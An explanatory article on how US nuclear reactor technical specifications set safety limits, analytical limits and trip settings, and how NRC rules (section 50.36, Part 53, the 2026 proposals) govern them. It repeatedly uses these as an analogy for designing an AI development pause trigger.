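# Safety limits, analytical limits and trip settings in reactor technical specifications, and their counterparts in an AI pause trigger

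## How a reactor is shut down to protect its barriers

A commercial nuclear power reactor in the United States runs under an operating licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Part of that licence, the technical specifications, sets binding limits and conditions on how the plant may operate. Several of these limits are set at different values of the same physical quantity, such as pressure, temperature or neutron flux. Beyond the safety limit, the metal that holds back the radioactive material may no longer be sound. The analytical limit comes before the safety limit and is the value at which the plant's safety calculations assume that an automatic shutdown begins. Technicians set the instruments that start the shutdown to act before the analytical limit is reached. A rule for halting AI development before it runs out of control would also have to act early enough on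 imperfect measurements, and the reactor scheme is an unusually detailed answer to that problem.

### Heat, barriers and the two reactor types

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and some of those neutrons split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods contain materials that absorb neutrons, such as boron or hafnium, and fully inserting the rods stops the chain reaction. Fission also leaves dozens of highly radioactive products in the fuel, including caesium-137, iodine-131 and strontium-90, and most of reactor safety is about keeping these from escaping.

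Three barriers keep a reactor's radioactive material from escaping. The first is the fuel cladding, sealed zirconium alloy tubes roughly 10 millimetres across and 4 metres long that hold the uranium in ceramic pellets about a centimetre long. The second is the reactor coolant pressure boundary, the steel pressure vessel and connected piping that hold the cooling water around the fuel. The third is the containment, which encloses all of this in about a metre of reinforced concrete or in a steel shell a few centimetres thick, according to the background chapter of the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

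American plants come in two types. In a pressurized-water reactor (PWR), water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure stays liquid at 315°C and heats a separate water loop, whose steam drives the turbine. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), the pressure is about half as high, the water boils in the core, and that steam goes straight to the turbine. About two-thirds of operating American plants are PWRs, according to the NRC's *Pressurized-water reactor (PWR)* glossary entry. Most of the examples below come from PWRs designed by Westinghouse.

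### Why cladding and pressure vessels fail

Water cools a fuel rod best through nucleate boiling, in which small bubbles form on the cladding and break away. The cladding then stays only slightly hotter than the boiling point of the surrounding water. If the rod gives off too much heat for the conditions, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, which carries heat away poorly. This is called departure from nucleate boiling, and it is the most important cooling failure in a PWR. According to the explanatory notes in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2001), the cladding under the film may become very hot and its zirconium may react with the water, leaving oxidized metal that is weaker and may break open. Overheating can also damage the cladding from inside, because a pellet that melts at its centre expands and pushes against the tube.

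In a BWR, fuel rods usually become poorly cooled because of dryout. Higher up the core, where much of the water has turned to steam, only a thin film of liquid wets each rod. When the film evaporates faster than the flow renews it, the rod dries out and the bare metal heats up quickly.

Fuel cladding can lose good cooling without failing. NRC staff, who use "critical boiling transition" for both departure from nucleate boiling and dryout, point out that the resulting temperature rise may be too small to weaken or melt the cladding. A limit set at the transition is therefore more conservative than one set at the point of actual damage. Operators cannot measure boiling transition, as the NRC (1983) noted in reviewing one fuel company's method for BWRs, so engineers express the remaining margin as a calculated ratio. Protection of the cladding thus depends on a model that relates measured power,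 flow, pressure and temperature to the transition.

Pressure is simpler, because instruments measure it and the pressure itself threatens the barrier. Designers choose the steel and the wall thickness for a design pressure, which in Westinghouse plants is 2,500 pounds per square inch absolute (psia, counted from a vacuum). Above that pressure, the margin against rupture shrinks. A rupture would breach the second barrier and drain the water that cools the first. Pressure rises when the core makes more heat than the rest of the plant removes, because water expands as it warms and a closed system leaves it little room.

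Several devices counteract such a rise before anything breaks. The pressurizer, a tank whose cushion of steam sets the pressure of the whole system, has a spray that condenses some of the steam. If the spray cannot keep up, relief valves open, partly to keep the pressure from reaching the level that would shut the reactor down. Above that level, safety valves open without needing a signal. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, they are designed to hold the pressure below 2,750 psia, ten percent above the design pressure.

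### A trip from sensor to falling rods

At a pressure between the relief valve and safety valve settings, the reactor protection system automatically shuts down the reactor by inserting all the control rods at once. This is called a trip, or scram. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* gives a worked example of a high-pressure trip at 2,385 pounds per square inch gauge, or about 2,400 psia when atmospheric pressure is included.

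Four sensors measure the pressure in the pressurizer. Each feeds its own chain of instruments, called a channel, with separate wiring, equipment racks and power source. Each channel contains a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable setpoint. When the pressure reaches the setpoint, the channel trips. The bistable's output voltage drops to zero, which releases one relay in each of two independent sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. The trains act only when at least two of the four channels have tripped. Each train then cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens. The two breakers are in series on the line that powers the control rod drives, so opening either one cuts the power. The drives then release 40 to 60 clusters of rods, which drop into the core under their own weight.

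This arrangement tolerates faults mainly because of two features. The first is two-out-of-four voting, which prevents one faulty channel from shutting down a healthy plant or blocking a necessary trip. Technicians can also test a channel at full power by putting it in the tripped state, since any one of the remaining three can then complete the vote. The second is that the system trips when it loses power. Current must flow continuously to hold the rods out, so a dead power supply or a broken wire pushes the plant toward shutdown. BWRs depend on stored energy instead, because their rods enter from below and pressurized accumulators have to drive them upward.

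The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* (RPS stands for reactor protection system) lists sixteen representative trip signals and the purpose of each. The high neutron flux trip limits the power level. Low coolant flow trips the reactor because the core would soon lack cooling. High pressure trips it because the pressure boundary is threatened, and low pressure does so because the cladding is closer to departure from nucleate boiling. A serious disturbance usually changes several of these variables, so if one signal fails, another can still trip the reactor.

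During a reactor shutdown, sensors lag, relays take time to release, and the rods take time to fall. Pressure or temperature may keep rising during this delay. The plant's safety calculations therefore assume deliberately long response times, and the times measured in startup tests at several plants were shorter.

Risk studies at two plants indicate how much safety depends on the trip. Failures of the protection system accounted for 6.3 percent of the estimated core damage risk at the Surry plant and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah, according to the NRC manual. Those shares are small because the system rarely fails. If it were sure to fail, core damage would be roughly 1,300 times more likely at Surry and 450 times more likely at Sequoyah, a multiple known as the "risk achievement factor."

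### The heat that remains

Inserting the rods ends fission almost at once, but the fuel keeps producing heat as the fission products in it decay. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter from a training handbook, this decay heat is roughly 7 percent of the previous power level immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent after an hour and about 1 percent after a day. It then falls much more slowly and stays significant for weeks or months. In a big plant, 1 percent of full power is 30 million watts (Touran, 2011).

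The handbook also has a formula for rough estimates, which treats the whole core as if it had one half-life:

heat at time *t* = initial decay heat × (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

The chapter's worked example takes a reactor that had been running at 120 megawatts and assumes that its decay heat has a half-life of one hour. The heat then falls from 8.4 megawatts to about 2 kilowatts after twelve hours. By the chapter's general percentages, it would still be more than a megawatt, several hundred times as much. The two figures differ because a real core contains hundreds of radioactive substances. Short-lived ones produce most of the heat in the first minutes and long-lived ones produce most of it over the following days, so a half-life that fits the start greatly underestimates the later heat.

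The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows the danger of the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. On March 11, 2011, the three operating reactors scrammed when an earthquake struck, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electrical grid, and emergency diesel generators took over until a tsunami flooded the site. At Unit 1, the generators failed 51 minutes after the earthquake and the batteries nine minutes later, according to the National Research Council's timeline. Without power, the operators lost monitoring, control and cooling. Fuel overheated and melted in all three reactors, hours or days after the chain reaction had stopped. A trip protects the barriers only if something keeps removing heat afterwards, so the protection system can also start emergency cooling pumps, and safety calculations have to follow an accident well past shutdown.

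### The order of the layers

Those calculations make up the safety analysis, the part of a licence application that shows how the plant survives a defined set of abnormal events and accidents. The technical specifications derive from it. In an example for BWRs from the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, the safety analysis assumes that reactor coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, so 1,325 becomes a limit in the technical specifications. Once the NRC approves the technical specifications, they are attached to the operating licence. They also set rules for the protective equipment, such as how long a plant may keep running with one channel out of service.

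For a variable that becomes dangerous as it rises, the levels run in this order:

| Level, going up | What it is | Why the next level lies higher |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The band in which the control systems hold the variable | Ordinary swings should not shut the plant down |
| Trip setting | The value at which the bistable in each channel switches | Instruments have errors and drift between tests |
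| Analytical limit | The value at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action starts | The variable keeps rising while the signal travels and the rods fall |
| Safety limit | The licence limit that protects a barrier; exceeding it requires shutdown | The limit rests on cautious criteria, so damage need not begin there |
| Damage | The cladding or the pressure boundary fails | |

For a variable that is dangerous when it falls, such as the water level in a BWR, the same order runs from high values to low. In the Westinghouse pressure example, normal operation is near 2,200 psia and the trip setting is near 2,400. The trip setting is therefore about 100 psi below the design pressure and 350 psi below the limit that the safety valves must keep the pressure from exceeding.

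Engineers work out these levels from the top down, the reverse of the order in which a disturbance reaches them. They determine what would damage the barrier and place the safety limit short of that. They then use the safety analysis to find the analytical limit, the latest point at which protection can start without the variable reaching the safety limit. Finally, they subtract an allowance for instrument error to get the trip setting. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011), written for the company's small mPower reactor design, covers this last step, choosing settings so that the trip satisfies the analytical limit.

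Only the trip setting is connected to hardware. The analytical limit is a value in a calculation, and no device in the plant switches when the pressure passes it. It still matters, because a trip that starts after the pressure has passed the analytical limit takes the plant outside the conditions that the safety analysis covered, where the barrier may well survive but nobody has shown in advance that it will.

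An AI rule on this pattern would need a danger to guard against, a measurement and an action. The danger is an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster still, until abilities grow more quickly than people can follow or correct. The measurement would probably come from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, such as whether it can finish research tasks that take skilled people several days. The action would come from a pause trigger, a condition fixed in advance that, when met, halts or slows AI development. The question is what the safety limit, analytical limit and trip setting would be for such a trigger, given how uncertain the measurements are and how far abilities might keep rising after the order to stop.

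## What the regulation requires

A safety limit or trip setting derived from the safety analysis binds a plant's owner only once it is in the licence. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires every licence to operate a reactor to include technical specifications. The NRC's rules on their content are in section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36). The current text, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, lists categories of limits and attaches duties to them, but leaves the pressures, temperatures and power levels to each plant's own analysis.

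A company that wants to run a reactor proposes the specifications in its licence application. It must also submit a summary of the reasons for them, called the bases. The bases do not become part of the specifications, so they do not bind the plant as the limits do. The NRC's explanatory notes for Westinghouse plants, which describe how cladding fails under a film of steam, are an example of such bases.

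### Safety limits and protective settings

Safety limits apply to important process variables, the physical quantities that describe the plant's state. Each limit must be "necessary to reasonably protect the integrity" of certain physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. Because the definition concerns the barriers rather than the radiation dose to people outside, the duties triggered by exceeding a limit apply even if no radioactivity escapes.

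Under Section 50.36, if a plant exceeds any safety limit, the licensee (the company that holds the licence) must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, review what happened, and record the cause and the basis for the steps it took to prevent a repeat. It may not run the reactor again until the NRC authorizes it. The regulation makes no exception for brief or harmless excursions, and it leaves the shutdown deadline to the plant's technical specifications.

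Under the parallel clause for fuel reprocessing plants, which recover usable material from spent fuel, operators need not shut down a process if doing so would further reduce the margin of safety. The reactor clause has no such exception, probably because inserting the control rods almost always makes a reactor safer.

A limiting safety system setting (LSSS) is a setting for an automatic protective device, such as the bistable that trips the reactor at high pressure. Several numbers in a channel could count as the LSSS, but where the variable has a safety limit, the licensee must choose the setting so that automatic action "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded." A setting does not meet this requirement if it starts the trip below the limit but the pressure still exceeds the limit while the rods fall. For reactors the action must be automatic, whereas the clause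 for reprocessing plants also accepts manual action.

Some settings are for variables that have no safety limit. For example, Westinghouse plants trip on low coolant flow, but their standard safety limits are on power, temperature and pressure. Section 50.36 allows this by tying the settings to variables with "significant safety functions", a wider group than the variables with safety limits.

The licensee has more discretion when the automatic safety system is faulty than when a safety limit is exceeded. If it finds during operation that the system does not function as required, it must take "appropriate action, which may include shutting down the reactor." It must notify the NRC and review the matter in both cases, but section 50.36 does not require the NRC's authorization to resume operation after a fault in the safety system.

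| Event | What the licensee must do | Condition for running normally again |
|---|---|---|
| The plant exceeds a safety limit | Shut down | The Commission authorizes it |
| The automatic safety system does not function as required | Take appropriate action, which may include shutdown | None in section 50.36 beyond the review |
| The plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation | Shut down or follow a remedial action that the specifications permit | The plant meets the condition again |

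The difference makes sense because a barrier may already be damaged once a variable has passed a safety limit, and somebody has to find out before the plant restarts. When a channel is faulty, the barriers may be undamaged and three other channels still in service, so shutting down is only one of several reasonable remedies. However, "appropriate action" is a vague requirement, since it covers everything from one channel slightly out of adjustment to a complete loss of automatic protection. The limiting conditions for operation supply most of the missing detail. A rule that pauses AI development would also have to settle who may end the pause, and whether a fault in the measurements should trigger one.

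### Conditions for continued operation

Limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) make up most of a plant's technical specifications. They are "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment" with which the plant can operate safely. They let a plant with a broken pump or a failed channel keep running for a time under set terms, such as repairing the fault or putting the failed channel in the tripped state. Section 50.36 requires an LCO for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

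- Criterion 1 covers instruments that detect a significant abnormal degradation of the reactor coolant pressure boundary and indicate it in the control room. Leak detectors are the obvious case.
- Criterion 2 covers a process variable, design feature or operating restriction that serves as an initial condition in the analysis of a design basis accident (one the plant must be designed to withstand) or a transient (a lesser disturbance). The event must involve the failure of a barrier or a threat to one.
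- Criterion 3 covers equipment on the "primary success path", meaning the equipment that the analysis relies on to bring such an event under control. Trip channels and emergency cooling pumps belong here.
- Criterion 4 covers equipment that is "significant to public health and safety", judging by past operation or by probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are and how much harm they would do.

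Criterion 2 matters for the trip settings because a calculation that shows pressure staying below the safety limit is valid only if the reactor started within the ranges of power, temperature and pressure that the calculation assumed. A reactor that started outside those ranges could trip at the right setting and still exceed the limit.

Criterion 4 covers equipment that the standard accident calculations may leave out. The NRC named four systems that meet it. Reactor core isolation cooling, or the isolation condenser at some plants, cools a BWR core that has lost its normal path for steam. Residual heat removal carries away decay heat. Standby liquid control pumps neutron-absorbing boron solution into a BWR if the control rods fail to go in. The recirculation pump trip cuts a BWR's power by reducing the flow through its core.

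The remaining categories support these limits. Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that keep equipment at the necessary quality and show that the plant is within its limits. Without them, a channel could drift from the setting in the licence for years. Design features are characteristics, such as materials and geometric arrangements, that would significantly affect safety if altered and that no other category covers. Administrative controls deal with organization, procedures, recordkeeping, audits and reporting. The NRC develops specifications for permanently closed power reactors case by case.

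### How the analytical limit enters

Section 50.36 does not use the term "analytical limit" and relates the device's setting directly to the safety limit. An analytical limit is still necessary, because the section requires the specifications to be derived from the analyses in the safety analysis report, and those analyses must assume a value at which a trip begins in order to simulate it.

The term "analytical limit" comes from guidance and industry standards. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.105 endorses an International Society of Automation standard that defines the limit and places the trip setting relative to it. Regulatory guides describe methods that the NRC staff accept, but licensees may propose others.

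The term "analytical limit" also has some legal force through Section 50.55a, which applies a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 603, to the protection systems of plants whose construction the NRC has approved since 1999. The standard calls for a documented method for calculating the allowance between the analytical limit and the device's setpoint. The NRC planned to publish a final rule adopting the standard's 2018 edition on October 30, 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

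The analytical limit is in the safety analysis, while the safety limit and the protective settings are in the technical specifications, which are part of the licence. A licensee needs the NRC's approval to change the technical specifications, but it can change parts of the safety analysis report without prior approval if the change passes the tests in section 50.59. An analytical limit can therefore sometimes change without a licence amendment.

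### Why the NRC added the four criteria

The four criteria date from 1995. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published the original section 50.36 on December 17, 1968, without a test for deciding what belonged in an LCO. In an accompanying statement, the Commission emphasized preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, and said it expected applicants to identify items "directly related to maintaining the integrity of the physical barriers". The rule did not change the specifications in licences issued before January 16, 1969. If such a licence had none designated, the entire safety analysis report counted as its technical specifications.

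The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (1995), the government's daily record of new rules, that specifications had also grown since 1969 to include almost every requirement on the operation of a plant. Each change needed a licence amendment, and applications for amendments increased several-fold. The NRC concluded that the volume had diverted its staff and the licensees from the more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety."

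In a 1979 case about the Trojan plant in Oregon, an NRC appeal board took a narrower view, holding that technical specifications were for conditions necessary to prevent events posing "an immediate threat to the public health and safety." Applying that idea to hundreds of individual requirements took another 16 years. In 1982 the NRC proposed splitting the specifications into a core that needed its approval for every change and a supplement that mostly did not. It put the plan aside, partly because it could not define which requirements belonged in which group.

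Two studies in 1985, one by an NRC task group and one by an industry committee, proposed criteria for deciding which requirements belonged in technical specifications. The NRC published three of them in an interim policy statement in 1987, along with a list of systems that experience and risk assessment had shown to be important. By 1992 it had rewritten the standard specifications for the main American reactor designs. In 1993 it turned the idea behind the list into Criterion 4, and on July 19, 1995, it wrote all four criteria into section 50.36.

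The amendment let licensees move LCOs that met none of the criteria into documents they control, such as the safety analysis report. The NRC expected this to reduce unnecessary disturbances, because an LCO on a minor item can force a plant to change power or shut down, which carries some risk. Conversion was voluntary. The staff did not apply the criteria to safety limits because of their "more direct link" to protecting the barriers.

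The NRC received only three letters on the proposed rule, but some contained substantial objections. An industry representative argued that Criterion 4 went beyond the legal standard of adequate protection and needed clearer guidance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, had already asked for a clearer definition of "significant to public health and safety". The NRC adopted the rule anyway and expected to refine such phrases as it gained experience with risk assessment.

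Another commenter feared that moving requirements out of the licence would make them harder to enforce and give the public fewer chances to take part. The NRC answered that every conversion would be a licence amendment, open to public participation. This does not address later changes. Once a requirement is in a document that the licensee controls, many changes to it need no amendment, and reducing the number of amendments was one of the NRC's aims.

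The same commenter found it odd that an industry able to quantify nuclear risk could not quantify the harm from overlong specifications, and suggested that the harm might not exist. The NRC conceded that the harm could be measured only to a limited extent, and relied on its judgement that attention should go to the items that matter most. That judgement is plausible, but the 1995 notice offers little direct evidence that overlong specifications had made any plant less safe.

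### Newer reactors under Part 53

The categories in section 50.36 come from a framework built mainly for water-cooled reactors. In 2019 Congress called for an alternative suited to a wider range of designs. The NRC proposed one in 2024, as Part 53 of the same title, and published the final rule on March 30, 2026. Applicants may choose Part 53 or the older framework.

eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* covers the technical specifications for Part 53 plants. LCOs, surveillance requirements and administrative controls carry over in much the same words, and "design elements" replaces "design features". A plant that does not meet an LCO must still shut down or follow a permitted remedial action.

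Its list of categories replaces safety limits and LSSS with limits on the inventory of radioactive material and "operating limits", which are limits that, if exceeded, could lead to the failure of a required safety function. The inventory limits cover material that could cause a release above the rule's safety criteria in a design basis accident. This moves the emphasis from the soundness of particular barriers to the performance of safety functions and the size of a possible release.

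Section 53.710 also omits much of what makes a safety limit strict in section 50.36. It does not require an automatic device to act before the plant exceeds an operating limit, or require the plant to shut down if it exceeds one. It does not reserve the decision to restart for the Commission. The NRC could write such duties into an individual plant's specifications, but this section does not guarantee them.

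The NRC (2026) received 152 submissions on the proposed Part 53 and answered them in a document published with the final rule. The company Hybrid Power Technologies criticized section 53.710 as too prescriptive and proposed replacement wording that it said mirrored section 50.36. The NRC refused, replying that the new section applies only to safety-related equipment, probably fewer items than section 50.36 covers, and that the required content is "similar". It had deliberately kept the wording consistent with section 50.36 so that lessons from decades of technical specifications would carry over.

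That reply concerns equipment, and the NRC gives no reason in its responses on this part of the rule for leaving out safety limits and LSSS. One likely reason is that reactor designs vary. In water-cooled reactors, known combinations of power, pressure and temperature can damage the cladding on the fuel rods. Some newer designs dissolve their fuel in molten salt and have no cladding, so a rule built around the traditional barriers would fit them poorly.

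### The 2026 proposals

The rules for plants under the older framework may also change. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The largest reactor proposal so far is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh described it as stripping out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

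The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 16, 2026, and the comment period closed on August 31. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timetable listed the final rule for February 26, 2027. On October 28, the trade writer gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different measure was the first major change to reactor rules finalized under the order. That measure lets applicants use safety evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized.

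None of the 17 major provisions that the NRC summarizes in its July proposal would change section 50.36, but several would affect the analysis from which the specifications derive. The most relevant one would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in section 50.2, which holds the definitions for all of Part 50. At present, section 50.49 defines a design basis event only for testing whether electrical equipment can survive an accident. There the term covers normal operation (including disturbances expected during a plant's life), design basis accidents, and external events and natural phenomena that the plant must be designed for.

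A draft guide, DG-1454, would add fixed, data-based thresholds for sorting events into those within and those beyond the design basis, and would set out a graded approach to assessing each group. This could change trip settings, because engineers choose an analytical limit that keeps the plant safe in the worst event the limit has to cover. If that event were reclassified as beyond design basis and assessed less strictly, the analytical limit could move closer to the safety limit without any amendment to section 50.36.

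The proposal would also drop the explicit requirement to analyse a control rod ejection in a PWR or a control rod drop in a BWR, and applicants could propose a different accident instead. In an ejection, the housing around a control rod drive breaks and the coolant pressure forces the rod out of the core. Power surges within a fraction of a second, so the accident is a demanding test of the high neutron flux trip.

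Two changes to section 50.59 would give licensees more freedom. One would let them use numerical risk results to show that a change to the plant increases risk no more than minimally. The other would let them change some calculation methods without NRC review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The second change matters for the trip settings because a new method could change the calculated margin to boiling transition even if the plant stayed the same. The licensee would still need an amendment to change a number in the technical specifications.

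A separate proposal in September 2026 would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear plants and reduce routine recordkeeping, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Section 50.36 relies on other sections to specify the reports that a power reactor's licensee must make after exceeding a limit, so the proposal could change those reports without changing the duty to shut down.

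## Safety limits and how their values are chosen

Engineers set each safety limit that section 50.36 requires on a variable that they can measure or calculate and that changes before a barrier fails. They place the limit short of the point where they expect damage.

In its 2021 bases for General Electric BWRs, the NRC calls this a "stepback approach" and says it is necessary because fuel damage is "not directly observable". Radioactivity that leaks into the coolant through small cracks in the cladding builds up gradually, and operators can measure it continuously. But once overheating has made holes in the cladding, the rods are close to conditions in which it could fail on a large scale. A limit on leakage would come too late, so the limit applies to the cooling conditions that come before overheating. A rule for pausing AI development would need a similar early marker if the harm became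 visible only once it was under way.

The legal starting point for fuel limits is General Design Criterion 10, one of the NRC's basic design rules. It requires a reactor to stay within "specified acceptable fuel design limits" during normal operation and the disturbances a plant should expect in its lifetime. Rarer accidents may exceed those limits, but the safety analysis must then show that the release of radioactivity would be acceptable.

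### The boiling limit in a PWR

The main limit on fuel cooling in a PWR uses the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR). This is the heat flux (heat passing through each unit of cladding surface) at which nucleate boiling would break down, divided by the actual heat flux. A film of steam forms on a rod at a DNBR of 1, so a rod at a DNBR of 2 could give off twice as much heat before the film formed.

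The actual heat flux follows from the reactor's power. The heat flux at which boiling breaks down comes from a correlation, a formula fitted to experiments, because the boiling is too complicated to calculate from basic physics. Fuel companies build electrically heated copies of fuel bundles, raise the power until boiling breaks down, and record the conditions. They can repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, at different pressures and flows, because the copies contain no nuclear fuel.

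No correlation matches every test. If the calculated value for a test divided by the measured one is 1.05, the correlation overestimated the safe heat flux by 5 percent. This error is in the dangerous direction, because a reactor rod in that condition would lose good cooling at a calculated DNBR of 1.05, not 1. The limit therefore has to be high enough to cover nearly all such overestimates.

The NRC usually takes "nearly all" to mean the 95/95 criterion. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse PWR, the bases in the NRC's *Advanced Passive 1000 (AP1000) Generic Technical Specification Traveler (GTST)* (2014) require at least a 95 percent probability, at a 95 percent confidence level, that the hottest rod in the core does not depart from nucleate boiling.

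The 95 percent probability accounts for the scatter of the tests around the correlation. If many rods sat exactly at the limit, at least 95 percent of them would still have good cooling. The 95 percent confidence accounts for the limited number of tests, which could by luck have shown too little scatter. If experimenters repeated the whole test programme many times and calculated a new limit each time, about 95 percent of those limits would meet the probability requirement.

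The NRC's *Final Model Safety Evaluation* (2018) gives the formula for the corresponding limit in BWRs:

limit = *m* + *k* × *s*

Here *m* is the average of the test ratios, *s* is their standard deviation, and *k* is a factor that depends on the number of tests. The Technical Specifications Task Force is a joint body of reactor owners' groups that proposes changes to the standard specifications. Its *Transmittal of TSTF-564, "Safety Limit MCPR"* (2017) lists *k* as 1.7625 for 500 tests, 1.7270 for 1,000 and 1.7024 for 2,000. With unlimited tests, *k* would fall to about 1.645.

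For a correlation that is right on average, with 1,000 tests and a scatter of 4 percent, the limit is 1 + 1.727 × 0.04 = 1.069, which rounds to 1.07. A scatter of 2 percent gives 1.03, and 5 percent gives 1.09. Most of the margin covers the scatter, since even unlimited testing would only lower the limit from 1.069 to 1.066.

The NRC's evaluation instead defines the test ratio as measured power over calculated power. The ratio of calculated to measured power is better suited to a limit that adds a margin to the average. The choice makes little difference in the 4 percent example, where the NRC's ratio gives 1.074 instead of 1.069.

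The AP1000 limit is a DNBR of at least 1.14 for the WRB-2M correlation. The standard specifications for older Westinghouse plants, which the NRC revised in 2021, give 1.17 for the WRB-1 and WRB-2 correlations. Both limits serve the same 95/95 criterion, so the AP1000 rule is no laxer. Its limit is probably lower because WRB-2M predicts its test results more closely. If each correlation were right on average and based on about 1,000 tests, a limit of 1.14 would imply a scatter of 7 or 8 percent, and 1.17 a scatter of 8 to 10 percent. The specifications name the correlation beside each limit because a DNBR value means little without it.

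The formula's two main assumptions are that the test results all come from one population and that they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). NRC staff usually check both when they review a new correlation, and if they find a problem, they may raise the average or the standard deviation as a penalty.

They also want to know how many tests there were. For older fuels whose manufacturers did not supply the number, the task force proposed a standard *k* of 1.8, arguing that any acceptable database would have at least 500 points. The staff replied that 1.8 might not always be enough, because it corresponds to 300 tests and a future correlation might need fewer points or use only part of its database to measure the scatter.

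The 5 percent in a 95/95 limit applies to a rod exactly at the limit, and plants normally run well above it. Most rods also have more margin than the hottest one, and a rod that departs from nucleate boiling does not necessarily break. The limit therefore does not imply a 5 percent chance that a reactor will damage its fuel.

### Fuel temperature and coolant pressure in a PWR

The second PWR limit keeps the centre of the fuel pellets from melting, because melting could break the cladding. The AP1000 limit is 5,080°F (about 2,800°C) for fresh fuel. It is lower for used fuel because fission products build up in the pellet and lower its melting point. The limit falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of heat produced per metric ton of uranium, a measure called burnup, so fuel with a burnup of 50,000 megawatt-days per ton has a limit of 4,790°F.

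This limit is set at the melting point, so its only margin is the difference between the centre of a pellet melting and the tube breaking. No instrument measures the temperature inside the pellets, so plants keep the heat that each foot of rod produces below the level at which calculations show melting.

The statistical criterion for melting is stated less consistently than the one for boiling. The AP1000 bases apply 95/95 to the hottest pellet in the core. In a review of Westinghouse's method for setting two of its trips, the NRC described the criterion as no melting in 95 percent of the fuel rods, at 95 percent confidence. Read literally, the NRC's wording would allow melting in one rod out of twenty, a far weaker criterion than protecting the hottest pellet.

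The pressure limit needs no correlation. The Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) lets the pressure rise at most 10 percent above the design pressure during a disturbance. For a design pressure of 2,500 psia, the limit is:

2,500 × 1.10 = 2,750 psia

Subtracting atmospheric pressure, about 14.7 psi, from 2,750 psi absolute gives 2,735.3 pounds per square inch gauge (psig), which the standard Westinghouse specifications round to 2,735. The AP1000 specifications use 2,733.5 psig because they add 10 percent to the design pressure in gauge units, 2,485 psig. The 1.5 psi gap is 10 percent of atmospheric pressure and makes no practical difference to the steel.

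A test done before a plant first runs gives direct evidence that the coolant system can withstand more pressure than the safety limit. With no fuel in the core, the plant's owner must fill the system with water and raise the pressure to 125 percent of the design value. That is about 3,106 psig, some 370 psi above the safety limit.

The test is weaker evidence about the same steel decades later, because neutrons from the core gradually make a reactor vessel more brittle. Steel is also less ductile when cold. These effects help explain why the pressure limit also applies during most shutdown conditions, while the AP1000's two fuel limits apply only when the reactor is starting up or producing power.

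### Curves for a ratio that no instrument reads

Since no instrument reads DNBR, engineers turn the fuel limits into permitted combinations of power, coolant pressure and coolant temperature, which instruments do read.

To draw the curves, engineers assume a coolant flow and a distribution of power within the core. They choose a pressure and a power level, then calculate how hot the coolant can be before the DNBR falls to its limit. Repeating the calculation at other power levels gives a curve, and repeating it at other pressures gives one curve for each pressure. The permitted temperature falls as power rises, because the rods give off more heat and the water must be cooler to keep the DNBR above its limit. The permitted temperature rises with pressure, because water boils at a higher temperature under more pressure.

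DNBR is only one of the conditions that bound the permitted region. In its 2001 bases for Westinghouse plants, the NRC lists four:

- The lowest DNBR in the core must not fall below the value used in the safety analysis.
- The centre of the fuel must stay below its melting temperature.
- On average, the water in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor vessel, must not hold more heat than liquid water can hold without boiling.
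- The proportion of steam at the core exit must stay within the range for which the DNBR correlation is valid.

At each power level, the curve follows whichever condition the plant would reach first.

The last two conditions protect the measurements and calculations more than the fuel. The overtemperature trip, which guards against low DNBR, uses the rise in coolant temperature across the core as a measure of power. Boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter, so if the hot leg boiled, the trip would underestimate the power. A correlation is also unreliable for steam conditions that nobody has tested. The permitted region therefore ends where engineers can no longer show that the core is safe, even if the fuel might be fine beyond it.

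The AP1000 curves use the temperature of the water entering the vessel, while older Westinghouse curves use the average temperature. The AP1000 bases also replace the condition on average hot-leg heat with a requirement to show that the temperature-based trips still protect the core when some streams in the hot leg are close to boiling.

A curve is valid only while the flow and the power distribution stay close to what the calculation assumed. The limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) therefore restrict pressure, temperature and flow more tightly than the safety limits do. The technical specifications forbid the plant from exceeding the curves, but the curves themselves are in a separate document, the core operating limits report, so a licensee can update them for a new load of fuel without changing the wording of the safety limit.

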